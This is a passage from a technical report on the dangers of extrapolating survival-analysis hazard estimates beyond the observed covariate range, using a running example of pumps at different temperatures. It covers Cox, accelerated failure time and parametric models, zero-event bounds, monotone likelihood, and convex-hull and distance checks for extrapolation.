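# Estimating hazard outside the observed range of a covariate

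## Hazard, covariates and the edge of the data

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or a machine breakdown. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among units that have not yet had it. The hazard usually depends on covariates, which are measurable properties of the unit or its surroundings, such as a patient's age or a machine's operating temperature. Any dataset covers only some values of a covariate, and people often need the hazard at another. For example, a manufacturer whose pumps have run for years in temperate countries may want to sell them to a refinery in a desert. Estimating the hazard there is extrapolation, which is a problem because standard software returns a number even if the data contain no evidence about desert conditions.

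### Hazard and exposure

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, describes the hazard h(t) as the instantaneous event rate for an individual who has survived to time t. Because the rate is conditional on survival, it can be high even when few events occur. For example, the hazard at age 100 is very high, although few people die at that age because few reach it.

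We can turn this rate into a probability by first adding it up over time. The total is the cumulative hazard H(t), the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t. Clark and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the number of events one would expect each individual to have by time t if the event could repeat. Surviving to t means surviving every short interval up to t, and the product of those survival probabilities is exp(−H(t)). The probability of an event by time t is therefore 1 − exp(−H(t)). This is almost equal to H(t) when H(t) is small (an H(t) of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.00995), but the gap widens as H(t) grows, since H(t) can exceed 1 while the probability stays below it.

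Suppose an engineer runs twelve pumps for up to 1,000 hours. Three fail, after 200, 500 and 800 hours. She removes one after 500 hours because another plant needs it, and the other eight are still running at the end. For each of the nine pumps that did not fail, she knows only that the time to failure is longer than the time she watched it. These observations are called censored. Observations of patients are censored when the study ends before the event, when someone drops out of contact, or when a different event makes further follow-up impossible.

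Every unit, censored or not, contributes the time it was observed before any event. The total is the exposure, here 200 + 500 + 800 + 500 + 8 × 1,000 = 10,000 pump-hours. If the hazard is constant, the natural estimate is events divided by exposure, or 3/10,000 = 0.0003 per hour. The cumulative hazard H over 1,000 hours is then 0.3, and the probability that a pump fails in that time is 1 − exp(−0.3), about 26%.

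The calculation assumes that the censoring carries no information about what would have happened next. If the engineer gave away the one pump because it had begun to rattle, the estimate is probably too low.

### What a regression model does

The twelve pumps all ran under the same conditions. When conditions differ, estimating a separate hazard for each set of conditions soon leaves too few units per estimate. A regression model instead uses an equation to link the covariates to the hazard, and the analyst estimates the equation's coefficients from all the units together. In the Cox model, the one medical researchers use most, the hazard is a baseline multiplied by exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where each x is a covariate and each b its coefficient. A one-unit increase in x₁ multiplies the hazard by exp(b₁), which is called the hazard ratio.

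Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part II* that once the baseline survival is known, one can easily obtain predictions for patients with any specified covariate values. In their example of women with ovarian cancer, a fitted model gives median survival times of 7.8, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0 years at stages I to IV. Their Cox model treats stage as a number from 1 to 4 with a linear trend, and the predicted medians roughly halve at each step. A user could also enter 5 in an equation of this kind, even though there is no stage V, and the same halving would give a median of about six months.

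An analyst can write a model's equation for every value of the covariate but can verify it only in or near the data. King and Zeng illustrate this with earnings in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. If a linear model predicts that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual earnings, it also predicts that fifty more years add $50,000. Checking a predicted hazard means comparing it with what happened to units at that covariate value. Where there was no exposure, this comparison is impossible, and measures of fit show only how well the model fits elsewhere.

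The relationship between the covariate and the hazard could plausibly change outside the observed range, because the event may come about in a different way there. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, retell a case from the reliability engineer Wayne Nelson in which a manufacturer spent heavily to remove a cause of failure that had appeared in testing at high stress but would never have occurred in actual use. An equation fitted to those failures would have described a mechanism that customers' machines did not have. It is just as possible, and more dangerous, for a mechanism to be absent from all the data but present at the target value, the covariate value at which someone wants the estimate.

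### Later times and other covariate values

With a hazard of 0.0003 per hour, H at 5,000 hours is 1.5, so each of the twelve pumps has a 78% chance of failing by then. But no pump ran for more than 1,000 hours, and the calculation assumes that the hazard stays the same for the next 4,000. This is extrapolation in time, and it has a large literature, mainly because health services must decide whether to pay for treatments whose trials end long before most patients die. In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, a guide written for the British body that appraises such treatments, Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020) report that several models often fit the trial data closely but diverge after the end of follow-up, sometimes giving dramatically different estimates of mean survival. There are no trial data from that period to help choose between them. In a later guide in the same series,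 *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26*, Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain how to obtain and report experts' judgements of long-term survival in such cases.

This report concerns extrapolation in a covariate, which Escobar and Meeker distinguish from extrapolation in time. If all the pumps ran at 20 °C, the hazard at 60 °C is in doubt from the first hour. Engineers who must certify a satellite component for 10 or 15 years of service may have only eight months to test it, so they run it hotter or at a higher voltage and use the results to estimate its life under normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker write that such a test always requires extrapolation in the variable that the engineers raised, and often in time as well. One of their examples is a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, provided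 that the faster pace does not change the number of cycles the bearing can withstand. The inference from ten months back to 12 years depends entirely on that assumption, which might well be false if the bearing never cools between loads.

The same logic applies to extrapolating over age and over a covariate, so lessons from the first carry over to the second. However, waiting provides the missing data only for age. If an engineer keeps the twelve pumps running at 20 °C for another 4,000 hours, she will learn whether the hazard rises with age, but she will still have no exposure at 60 °C.

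### What more data can settle

Estimates from small samples are uncertain because another sample would give a different estimate. This sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Three failures in 10,000 hours give a hazard estimate with a standard error of nearly 60% of the estimate. With 300 failures in a million hours, the standard error falls to about 6%.

Now suppose there is no sampling error. The engineer has tested so many pumps at 20 °C and 30 °C that she knows the hazards are exactly 3 and 6 failures per 10,000 hours. She wants the hazard at 60 °C. If the hazard rises linearly with temperature, it increases by 3 failures per 10,000 hours for every ten degrees. A log-linear hazard, which grows by the same factor with each unit of the covariate, doubles every ten degrees.

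| Temperature | Straight line (failures per 10,000 hours) | Log-linear (failures per 10,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C (observed) | 3 | 3 |
| 25 °C | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 30 °C (observed) | 6 | 6 |
| 40 °C | 9 | 12 |
| 60 °C | 15 | 48 |
| 80 °C | 21 | 192 |

Both equations fit the data perfectly. At 60 °C, one implies a 14% chance of failure within 100 hours and the other implies 38%. Testing another million pumps at 20 °C and 30 °C would not reduce that difference. Tests at 25 °C could help, but the two equations differ there by only 6%, so she would need about a thousand failures at that temperature to tell them apart. Even then, countless other equations would agree at 20, 25 and 30 °C and disagree at 60 °C.

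This second kind of uncertainty is model dependence, where two models fit the observed data about equally well but give different answers. The usual confidence interval does not account for it. King and Zeng illustrate this with a straight line and a quadratic curve that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. Further out, the curve falls outside the straight line's confidence interval, even though that interval widens with distance from the data. The interval is correct if the straight line is correct, but there is little reason to think it is far from the data. They describe this kind of analysis as a theoretical exercise "masquerading as empirical estimation".

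Even an unlimited amount of data does not help outside the observed range of a covariate, and Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains why for regressions in general. One can estimate an average outcome at some value of a covariate by averaging the observations in a band around that value and narrowing the band as the sample grows. Inside the observed range, this estimate converges to the right answer with hardly any assumptions. Outside it, the band is empty once it is narrower than the distance to the nearest data, however large the sample.

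Manski argues that continuity guarantees an outcome close to the one at the edge of the data only for covariate values near enough to that edge, and it gives no way to tell whether thirty degrees is near enough. Extrapolating further requires an assumption about the shape of the whole curve, and a test on the same data can show that the assumption is wrong only within the observed range. He sees only two ways to choose between models that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere: judging how plausible each one is, or collecting data at values where they differ.

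### A record without events

Often the record up to the limit contains no events. Such a record gives an upper bound on the hazard, though people tend to read it as proof of safety. If the hazard is a constant λ, the probability that n units of exposure pass without an event is exp(−λn), which is just under 5% when λn equals 3. Any hazard above 3/n would thus have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such records, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication. Their n is the number of patients (more than 30), so the bound is a probability per patient. If n is in hours of exposure, the bound is a hazard per hour. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

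The rule assumes that any event would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule also gives only an upper limit, which may be far above the true value. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that where regulators have drug companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects never seen in the trials, some of these effects are listed as more frequent than they really are.

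The 3/n bound holds only for the conditions under which the exposure was gathered. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that puts certain patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds, without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients there has been no cardiac arrest, so the bound is 3%. But the hospital chose those 100 because they were at low risk. For high-risk patients n is zero, so 3/n has no finite value and the record is compatible with any risk. The bound can also differ between groups within a single trial. If 3,000 people take a drug without a certain side effect and 60 of them are over eighty, the bound is 0.1% for the trial population and 5% for the over-eighties. If the trial excluded pregnant women, it provides no bound for them.

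ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model*, a software vendor's worked example, reproduces real test data on an electronic component from a textbook by Meeker and Escobar. Thirty units ran for 5,000 hours at 10 °C and none failed. That is 150,000 unit-hours, which gives an upper bound of 2 failures per 100,000 hours if the hazard was constant. At 40 °C, units of the same device did fail, the first after 1,298 hours. The test at 10 °C alone would have given no upper bound on the hazard at 40 °C.

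Anyone who has data only up to some value of a covariate and must estimate the hazard beyond it has the same problem, whether the covariate is a temperature, a dose or the capability of an AI system. They can seldom decline to answer. The pump is already on its way to the refinery, and somebody has to decide how often to inspect it. The engineer can take the estimate from the equation or look for other evidence to support one. The risk of relying on the equation depends on how far 60 °C is from her data and how much the equations she has no reason to reject disagree at that temperature.

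## See what Cox, accelerated failure time and parametric models assume beyond the data

In a survival regression, the analyst estimates some quantities from the data, then uses them in an equation to calculate the hazard at a target value x*. The common models differ in both the quantities and the equation.

### The Cox model

With one covariate, the Cox model is

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(βx),

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard at time t of a unit with x = 0. Analysts estimate β by maximising the partial likelihood, which has one factor for each event. The factor is the probability that the event struck the unit it did strike, given that it struck one of the units still at risk. Suppose one pump is running at 20 °C and two at 30 °C when one of the hotter pumps fails. If x is the number of degrees above 20, the factor is exp(10β) / (1 + 2 exp(10β)). The baseline hazard cancels because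 all three pumps share it. A β that doubles the hazard over ten degrees makes the factor 2/5, while a β of zero makes it 1/3. The estimate is the β that makes the product of all these factors as large as possible.

Each factor compares pumps that were running, so β summarises differences between 20 °C and 30 °C. To compare x* with an observed value x₀, the analyst computes the hazard ratio exp(β(x* − x₀)). If the hazard doubles every ten degrees, the ratio between 60 °C and 20 °C is 2⁴ = 16. The first doubling comes from the data, and the other three come from the assumption that the log hazard keeps rising linearly above 30 °C.

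The standard error of the log hazard ratio is the standard error of β multiplied by the distance |x* − x₀|. If β has a standard error of 0.02 per degree, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio against 20 °C runs from 1.4 to 3.0 at 30 °C, and from 3.3 to 77 at 60 °C. Like King and Zeng's interval around a straight line, these intervals make no allowance for a bend. The interval at 60 °C includes 5, the ratio if the hazard itself, and not its logarithm, rises in a straight line, but only because β is estimated imprecisely. With a hundred times as many failures, the standard error of β would fall to 0.002 and the interval at 60 °C would shrink to between 13.7 and 18.7. It would then exclude 5, although a straight-line hazard would match the rates at 20 °C and 30 °C just as well as before.

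The answer also depends on the scale the analyst uses for the covariate. Engineers often use the Arrhenius relationship, in which the log of a chemical reaction rate is linear in the reciprocal of absolute temperature. If the pumps' hazard follows such a rate and doubles between 20 °C and 30 °C, the hazard ratio at 60 °C is 12.5 instead of 16. At 25 °C, the two scales give results that differ by only about 0.6%. Escobar and Meeker explain that the relationship can work well if a single step controls the speed of the whole failure process, which engineers can seldom verify completely. Even then, the result depends heavily on one coefficient, the activation energy. In their example of an adhesive-bonded component designed for 50 °C, engineers expected from experience that this coefficient would be between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts, so a test at 120 °C would speed up ageing by a factor of between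 13 and 46.

The analyst must multiply a hazard ratio by the baseline hazard h₀(t) to get a hazard, and any error in the ratio has a large effect on survival. In the Cox model, the probability of surviving to t at x is the baseline survival probability raised to the power exp(βx). If 74% of pumps survive 1,000 hours at 20 °C, a ratio of 16 implies that 0.8% survive at 60 °C, and a ratio of 5 implies 22%. Both calculations use the baseline only at 1,000 hours, when the engineer had pumps under observation.

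### Accelerated failure time models

The Cox model multiplies the hazard, whereas an accelerated failure time model speeds up the clock. A unit at x goes through its life exp(γx) times as fast as a unit at x = 0, and its hazard is

h(t|x) = exp(γx) h₀(t exp(γx)).

The acceleration factor exp(γx) multiplies the hazard because the unit ages more in each hour, and it multiplies t because the unit has already reached a later point in its life. Rodríguez (2018) describes the reverse case in the lecture slides *Survival Analysis*, where someone who lives twice as long has half the risk of a person half their age.

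Suppose pumps age twice as fast for every ten-degree rise in temperature. After 1,000 hours at 60 °C, a pump has aged as much as it would in 16,000 hours at 20 °C. If no pump in the data ran for more than 1,000 hours or above 30 °C, none aged more than the equivalent of 2,000 hours at 20 °C. The observed part of the baseline therefore covers at most the first 125 hours at 60 °C. After that, the analyst is extrapolating in time as well as temperature, even if the pumps at 60 °C have run for fewer hours than many in the data.

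Leaving the shape of the baseline open, as Cox analysts do, does not help with extrapolation. Grama and Jaunâtre (2018) show in *Estimation of Extreme Survival Probabilities with Cox Model* that the usual estimate of baseline survival stays constant after the last observed time, which would mean that no unit still running at that point will ever fail. They replace the flat part with a Pareto curve, a standard model for the tail of a distribution. According to Escobar and Meeker, engineers running accelerated tests generally have to choose a complete parametric model because they must extrapolate in both time and stress.

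### Weibull and log-logistic hazards

A parametric model gives an equation for the baseline as well as for the covariate effect. The two distributions below each have a scale λ and a shape p. The Weibull hazard is

h₀(t) = pλ(λt)ᵖ⁻¹,

which rises with time if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. The log-logistic hazard is

h₀(t) = pλ(λt)ᵖ⁻¹ / (1 + (λt)ᵖ).

The two hazards are almost equal when λt is small, because the denominator is then close to 1. As λt grows, the log-logistic hazard approaches p/t, which falls with time for any shape parameter p.

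Putting the Weibull hazard into the accelerated failure time equation gives exp(pγx) h₀(t). The covariate now multiplies the baseline hazard by a factor that does not depend on time, as in the Cox model, with β = pγ. The Weibull is thus both a proportional hazards model and an accelerated failure time model, and Escobar and Meeker note that no other distribution has this property. In the log-logistic hazard, exp(γx) also appears in the denominator and does not factor out. *spsurv* (2020), which describes an R package for survival analysis, places the log-logistic in both the accelerated failure time and the proportional odds families. In a proportional odds model, the covariate multiplies the odds of having failed by time t, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of survival.

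Suppose a test covers values of a covariate x from 0 to 2 and ends at time 0.1, on a scale where λ = 1. The Weibull and log-logistic models both have shape 1.5, and each one-unit increase in x halves survival times. The Weibull hazard ratio against x = 0 is 2¹·⁵ˣ at any time. The log-logistic hazard ratio at time 0.1 is the Weibull ratio multiplied by (1 + 0.1¹·⁵) / (1 + (0.1 × 2ˣ)¹·⁵).

| x | Weibull hazard ratio | Log-logistic hazard ratio |
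|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 (observed) | 8 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 23 | 14 |
| 4 | 64 | 22 |
| 5 (target) | 181 | 28 |

At x = 2, the hazard ratios differ by about a fifth, and the proportions of units that fail during the test are even closer, at 22.4% for the Weibull and 20.2% for the log-logistic. An engineer would need to test about 1,400 units at x = 2 for those percentages to differ by two standard errors, and more if she estimated the shape and acceleration factor separately for each model. At x = 5, one hazard ratio is more than six times the other.

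The gap between the Weibull and log-logistic models comes from their baseline hazards at late times. A unit at x = 2 reaches a baseline age of 0.4 by the end of the test, and a unit at x = 5 would reach 3.2. The log-logistic hazard is 80% of the Weibull hazard at age 0.4 and 15% at age 3.2. Because the log-logistic hazard cannot rise above p/t, its hazard ratio at time 0.1 cannot exceed 33 for any x, and nothing in the test supports this ceiling. In the log-logistic model, 181 multiplies the odds of failure rather than the hazard. The odds of failure by time 0.1 rise from 0.032 at x = 0 to 5.7 at x = 5, which is a probability of 85%, compared with 99.7% for the Weibull.

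Choosing between proportional hazards and acceleration can matter even more than choosing a distribution. The Gompertz distribution, in which the log of the hazard rises linearly with time, can serve as the baseline for either. Rodríguez says it fits adult mortality in developed countries remarkably well. Suppose both versions give a hazard ratio of 8 at x = 2 and time 0.1, with the same doubling of pace per unit of x in the accelerated version. At x = 5 and the same time, the hazard ratio is 181 under proportional hazards and about 41,000 under acceleration, because the accelerated version uses the baseline hazard at time 3.2, and that hazard grows exponentially.

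With real data, the estimated acceleration factor also changes with the distribution. Rodríguez fits several models of the time until return to prison, using data on 1,445 released convicts. Each additional prior conviction multiplies that time by 0.896 in the Weibull model and by 0.872 in a log-normal model. Over ten convictions, this small difference compounds, giving factors of 0.33 and 0.25.

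All these calculations also hold the shape constant as x changes, and that assumption may fail. Escobar and Meeker discuss metal fatigue data in which lifetimes seem to vary less from specimen to specimen at higher stress. The statistical evidence for this is weak, but they would keep the changing spread in the model because it is typical of fatigue, and because a constant spread could make the estimates of life at low stress too optimistic. When an assumption barely affects the fit but strongly affects the extrapolation, knowledge of the material is a better basis for the choice than a significance test.

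### What flexible models do past the last observation

An analyst who distrusts these equations may instead use a flexible model, which estimates the shape of the curve from the data. Such models often work well inside the observed range, but they still need a rule for continuing the curve beyond it, and that rule is usually harder to see than the equation in a Cox model.

A natural spline consists of cubic curves that join smoothly at points called knots, and it is straight beyond the outermost knots. If the analyst uses one to model the log hazard, the log hazard is linear in the covariate outside the observed range, as in an ordinary Cox model, but the slope there comes mostly from the data near the edge of that range, so fewer events determine it. Spline models of survival over time behave the same way after follow-up ends.

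Tree-based models predict a constant value as a covariate moves beyond its observed range. A regression tree divides the observed covariate values into groups and predicts the average outcome in each group, and a random forest averages many trees. Any x* beyond the last dividing point falls into the outermost group. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a random forest's predictions always lie within the range of responses in the training data. In that paper's forecast of the 2015 corn yield, the random forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of ordinary linear regression. If a hazard is still rising at the edge of the data, a forest will underestimate it beyond the edge.

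Far from the data, Gaussian processes usually return to their starting assumptions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, with a prior mean (the curve expected before any data) and a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values at two points are related. With the usual kernels, this relation fades with distance. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021), a cosmology paper, states that far from the data the prediction is the prior mean and its uncertainty is the prior width. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a Gaussian process to fifteen noisy points between −1 and 1, taken from a function made of a sloping line plus a wave. Far outside that interval, the predictions fall back to the prior mean of zero, even though the sloping line continues.

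We can compare these rules on pumps whose hazard is known to rise smoothly from 3 to 6 failures per 10,000 hours between 20 °C and 30 °C.

| Model | Rule beyond 30 °C | Hazard at 60 °C (failures per 10,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, linear in temperature | Log hazard keeps its fitted slope | 48 |
| Natural spline | Log hazard keeps its slope at the edge | 48 |
| Random forest | Hazard stays at the level of the hottest group | At most 6 |
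| Gaussian process centred on the average log hazard | Hazard returns to the centre | 4.2 |

The Gaussian process predicts a lower hazard at 60 °C than the engineer observed at 30 °C. Its interval widens at first but stops at the prior width. With a prior standard deviation of 1 on the log hazard, the 95% interval at 60 °C runs from 0.6 to 30, which excludes 48, and it would be the same at 600 °C.

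Changing the kernel only replaces one extrapolation rule with another. Fernández, Rivera and Teh (2016), in *Gaussian Processes for Survival Analysis*, multiply a parametric baseline hazard by a number between 0 and 1, obtained by passing a Gaussian process through an S-shaped function. The kernel in their experiments makes the process linear in each covariate, so it does not return to its prior mean as a covariate grows. But the S-shaped function flattens out, so the hazard at an extreme covariate value approaches either zero or the full baseline. If the analyst chooses a baseline that is too low for x*, the process cannot correct it, because the multiplier never exceeds 1.

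Some methods are designed for extrapolation. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) transform the covariate and the response so that their relationship becomes nearly linear at the edge of the data, then extend the line. In their simulations, this outperformed random forests when the test points lay outside the training range. They prove that the error vanishes under certain conditions on the noise and the distributions, and they acknowledge that any method with such a guarantee must add assumptions about how the data arise. Their method predicts the median of a response, so applying it to hazards from censored data would take further work.

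### Why a good fit does not validate the extrapolation

Analysts routinely test whether a Cox model fits. A common test of proportional hazards compares the covariate value of each unit that failed with the average among the units at risk at that time, weighted by their fitted hazards. If the differences drift over time, the hazard ratio is probably changing. To check that the log hazard is linear in the covariate, the analyst can plot residuals that compare observed with expected events against the covariate and look for a curve. Both checks use only units in the data, so residuals from pumps at 20 °C to 30 °C cannot show that a seal softens at 50 °C.

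The two checks also test separate assumptions. The hazard ratio between 20 °C and 30 °C can be constant over time even if the log hazard changes slope sharply at 35 °C, so passing the proportional hazards test is no reason to trust exp(β(x* − x₀)).

Even a bend that runs through the observed range can be too small to detect there and still greatly change the hazard at the target. Suppose the engineer knows the hazards at 20 °C and 30 °C exactly, but suspects that the log hazard follows a quadratic instead of a line. For any quadratic through those two points, the log hazard departs from the line 48 times as far at 60 °C as at 25 °C, in the opposite direction. If the hazard at 25 °C is 5% below the log-linear value, the hazard at 60 °C is about 563 failures per 10,000 hours instead of 48, or 11.7 times the log-linear value. If it is 5% above, the hazard at 60 °C is about 4.6 failures per 10,000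 hours. She would need around 1,600 failures at 25 °C to detect a 5% departure at two standard errors. So even if a model passes every test on a few dozen failures, those data are compatible with hazards at 60 °C that differ by a factor of more than 100, even among quadratics alone.

Escobar and Meeker warn that a purely empirical model, such as a quadratic, can fit the available data excellently and still "provide nonsense extrapolations". Adding physics does not make it easier to tell from the data which equation is right. For example, the Eyring relationship, a refinement of Arrhenius with some theory behind it, multiplies the reaction rate by a power of the absolute temperature. Escobar and Meeker write that only extremely large amounts of data could separate the effect of this power from that of the activation energy. They also quote Nelson's remark that for certain products, such as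 motor insulation, engineers who find that the Arrhenius relationship does not fit should suspect the data first. This can be reasonable after decades of experience with one failure mechanism, but for a new kind of unit, a good fit within the observed range cannot replace that experience.

### No events, or events only at the top

If the record contains no events, the partial likelihood contains no information about β. SAS's *The PHREG Procedure*, the manual for a Cox regression program, defines the log partial likelihood as a sum over the distinct event times, so without events it is zero for every β. A million hours of running without failure at 20 °C and another million at 30 °C are equally compatible with a hazard that doubles, halves or stays constant with each ten-degree rise.

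With no events, a fully parametric model does give an estimate, but it is a useless one, a hazard of zero at every observed value. Rodríguez shows that the log-likelihood is the sum of the log hazards at the events minus the total cumulative hazard of all the units. Without events, only the cumulative hazard term remains, so the log-likelihood is highest when that term is zero. The 3/n rule at least gives an upper bound at the temperatures where the pumps ran.

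With a few events, the Cox model often breaks down in a different way. Suppose three pumps fail, all running at 30 °C, with equal numbers of pumps at 20 °C and 30 °C. Every factor in the partial likelihood then increases with β, so no finite β maximizes it. This is monotone likelihood. According to SAS's worked example, the estimate is infinite if, at each failure, the unit that failed had the highest covariate value of all those at risk. *Adjusted score functions for monotone likelihood in the Cox regression model* (2020) reports that this arises most often when every unit at one level of a categorical covariate is censored, and Yoneoka and Saito (2015), in *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data*, warn that it is likely even in large samples. *On estimation for accelerated failure time models* describes the same breakdown in those models,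 so switching to them from the Cox model does not avoid it.

Software does not always stop when this happens. SAS added an artificial yes-or-no variable to data on patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, so that the condition held. The coefficient rose by about 1 at each fitting step and reached 17.04 at the sixteenth, while the log-likelihood had practically stopped changing. The program printed a hazard ratio of 25,183,399. The main sign that this ratio was meaningless was the coefficient's standard error of 1,080.

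The usual remedy is a penalty that the statistician David Firth devised to reduce bias in small samples, and which Heinze and Schemper adapted to Cox models in *A solution to the problem of monotone likelihood in Cox regression* (2001). In place of log L, the log partial likelihood, the analyst maximises

log L + ½ log |I|,

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. As β runs towards infinity the information falls towards zero, and the penalty pulls the estimate back. *A modified score function for monotone likelihood* (2026) explains that in a large class of models, this is the same as finding the most probable value under a standard prior distribution known as Jeffreys' prior. With no events at all, the information is zero for every β and the penalty is undefined, so it cannot help there.

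For the myeloma data, the penalised hazard ratio is 45, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 6,005. If the artificial variable were the first step of a numerical scale, with data at 0 and 1, extrapolating to 2 under the log-linear form would square the ratio and both interval limits. The ratio would then be about 2,060, with an interval from 29 to 36,000,000.

Within the observed range, the penalty helps. In simulations of small biomarker studies, *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* found that penalised models converged more often than standard ones and became unbiased at smaller sample sizes. But the penalty cannot make up for a lack of events. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients with few deaths, used the penalty after the standard model produced enormous hazard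 ratios. The penalised hazard ratio for tuberculosis status was 7.6, with an interval from 0.73 to 1,041.

The three failed pumps show how much an extrapolated hazard can depend on the penalty. If the groups at 20 °C and 30 °C are large and equal, Firth's penalty has almost the same effect as adding half a failure to each, so the hazard ratio over ten degrees is 3.5/0.5 = 7. The analyst chooses the penalty's weight before seeing the data. Firth's weight is ½, but a weight of 1 would give a ratio of 4/1 = 4, and a weight of 0.1 would give 3.1/0.1 = 31. The data cannot rule out any of these ratios, since the probability that all three failures occur among the hotter pumps is 67% if the ratio is 7, 51% if it is 4 and 91% if it is 31. Going from 30 °C to 60 °C cubes the ratio, so the estimated hazard at 60 °C is 343 times the hazard at 30 °C with a weight of ½, 64 times with a weight of 1 and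 29,791 times with a weight of 0.1.

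## Check whether the target lies outside the data: convex hull and distance

The engineer can see without a test that 60 °C is outside data that end at 30 °C. With several covariates, this is harder to see, because a target can be far from every observation even if each of its values is common in the data. King and Zeng propose two tests. One checks whether the target is inside the convex hull of the data, and the other measures how much of the data is near it. Both use only the covariate values, so the engineer needs no model and can run them before any pump has failed.

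### The convex hull

With one covariate, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest observed value to the largest. With two, it is the polygon a rubber band would form around the plotted points. With any number of covariates, it is the set of all weighted averages of the observed rows, with non-negative weights that sum to one. King and Zeng call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and a prediction outside it extrapolation.

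Suppose the engineer rates temperature and pressure on scales from 1 to 4 and has run pumps at (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3) and (4,4). A customer wants to run one at temperature 2 and pressure 4. Both values occur in her data, so checking the covariates one at a time reveals no problem. But 4 is the highest pressure she has tested, and only the pumps at (4,4) ran at it. A weighted average of the rows can therefore have a pressure of 4 only if all the weight is on (4,4), which makes the temperature 4 as well, so the target (2,4) is outside the hull. The point (3, 2.5) is inside the hull, even though she has not tested it, because it is halfway between (2,1) and (4,4).

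With more covariates, a computer has to look for the weights. If x₁ to xₙ are the observed rows and t is the target, it needs weights that satisfy

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = t, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem with linear equations and inequalities. There is nothing to maximise, because we only need to know whether a solution exists. King and Zeng's contribution was to avoid constructing the hull, which can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces for n rows and k covariates. With 1,000 rows and 10 covariates, that is about 10¹⁵ faces, whereas the linear programme has 1,000 unknown weights and 11 equations. They report that solving it takes seconds even with very many covariates.

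### Distance and geometric variability

The hull test gives a yes or a no. To measure how far away the target is, King and Zeng use a modified form of a distance that the statistician J. C. Gower devised. For a target with values tₖ and an observed row with values xₖ, it is

G² = (1/K) Σ |tₖ − xₖ| / rₖ,

where K is the number of covariates and rₖ is the range of covariate k in the data. A G² of 0.3 means that the two points are, on average, 30% of the way across the data from each other. The formula also works for yes-or-no covariates, for which the difference is either 0 or 1.

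In the pump example, both ranges are 3. The distances from (2,4) to the five observed combinations, in the order listed above, are 0.67, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33. King and Zeng suggest summarising such distances by the share of rows nearer to the target than the geometric variability, a measure of the data's spread. They regard rows beyond this threshold as providing little empirical information about the target.

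King and Zeng describe the threshold, geometric variability, as roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations, but their software's code (*R/whatif.R*) computes half that average and counts each row's zero distance to itself. For the five combinations, the code's threshold is 0.21, so none of the data is near (2,4) and 20% is near (3, 2.5), namely the row at (3,2). Without the halving, the threshold would be 0.43 and the row at (4,4) would count as near (2,4). Anyone who reports the share of data nearby should therefore also report the threshold.

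### Where the two tests disagree

A target inside the hull can still be in an empty region. Suppose half of the pumps have run at 1,000 revolutions per minute, half at 3,000, and none in between. A speed of 2,000 is inside the hull, but its distance to every row is 0.5, which is more than the geometric variability of 0.25, so no data are near it. This gap matters when estimating the hazard because a shaft can vibrate violently at a critical speed between two speeds at which it runs smoothly. A speed of 3,400 is outside the hull but only 0.2 from half of the data.

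The political scientist Phil Schrodt raised this kind of case as an objection. King and Zeng reply in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that they had mentioned the exception themselves, that the distance measure is there to catch it, and that it affects only a trivially small part of the space of possible targets. The last point is weak because the space outside the hull is unbounded, so almost any exception is a small part of it, while people mostly ask about targets fairly close to their data.

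Outliers affect both tests. If one stray pump ran at 80 °C while all the others ran at 20 °C or 30 °C, the target of 60 °C would move inside the hull. Its distance from the 30 °C pumps would fall from 3 to 0.5, because the stray pump makes the range six times as wide. The share of data nearby would still be zero, since the geometric variability shrinks too. King and Zeng assume the analyst has already removed outliers. They add that an outlier can only hide an extrapolation, so a target outside the hull even with outliers included is certainly an extrapolation.

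The distance measure also has a weakness, because it averages over covariates and a large difference in one can be hidden by matches on the others. Suppose the engineer records each pump's temperature and twelve yes-or-no properties, such as whether it has a filter. If half the pumps have each property, and half ran at 20 °C and half at 30 °C, the geometric variability is 0.25. A pump that ran at 30 °C and matches a 60 °C target on all twelve properties is at a distance of 3/13 = 0.23 from it. This is below 0.25, so the pump counts as near. The hull test does not have this weakness, which is a good reason to run both.

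### Democracies and autocracies

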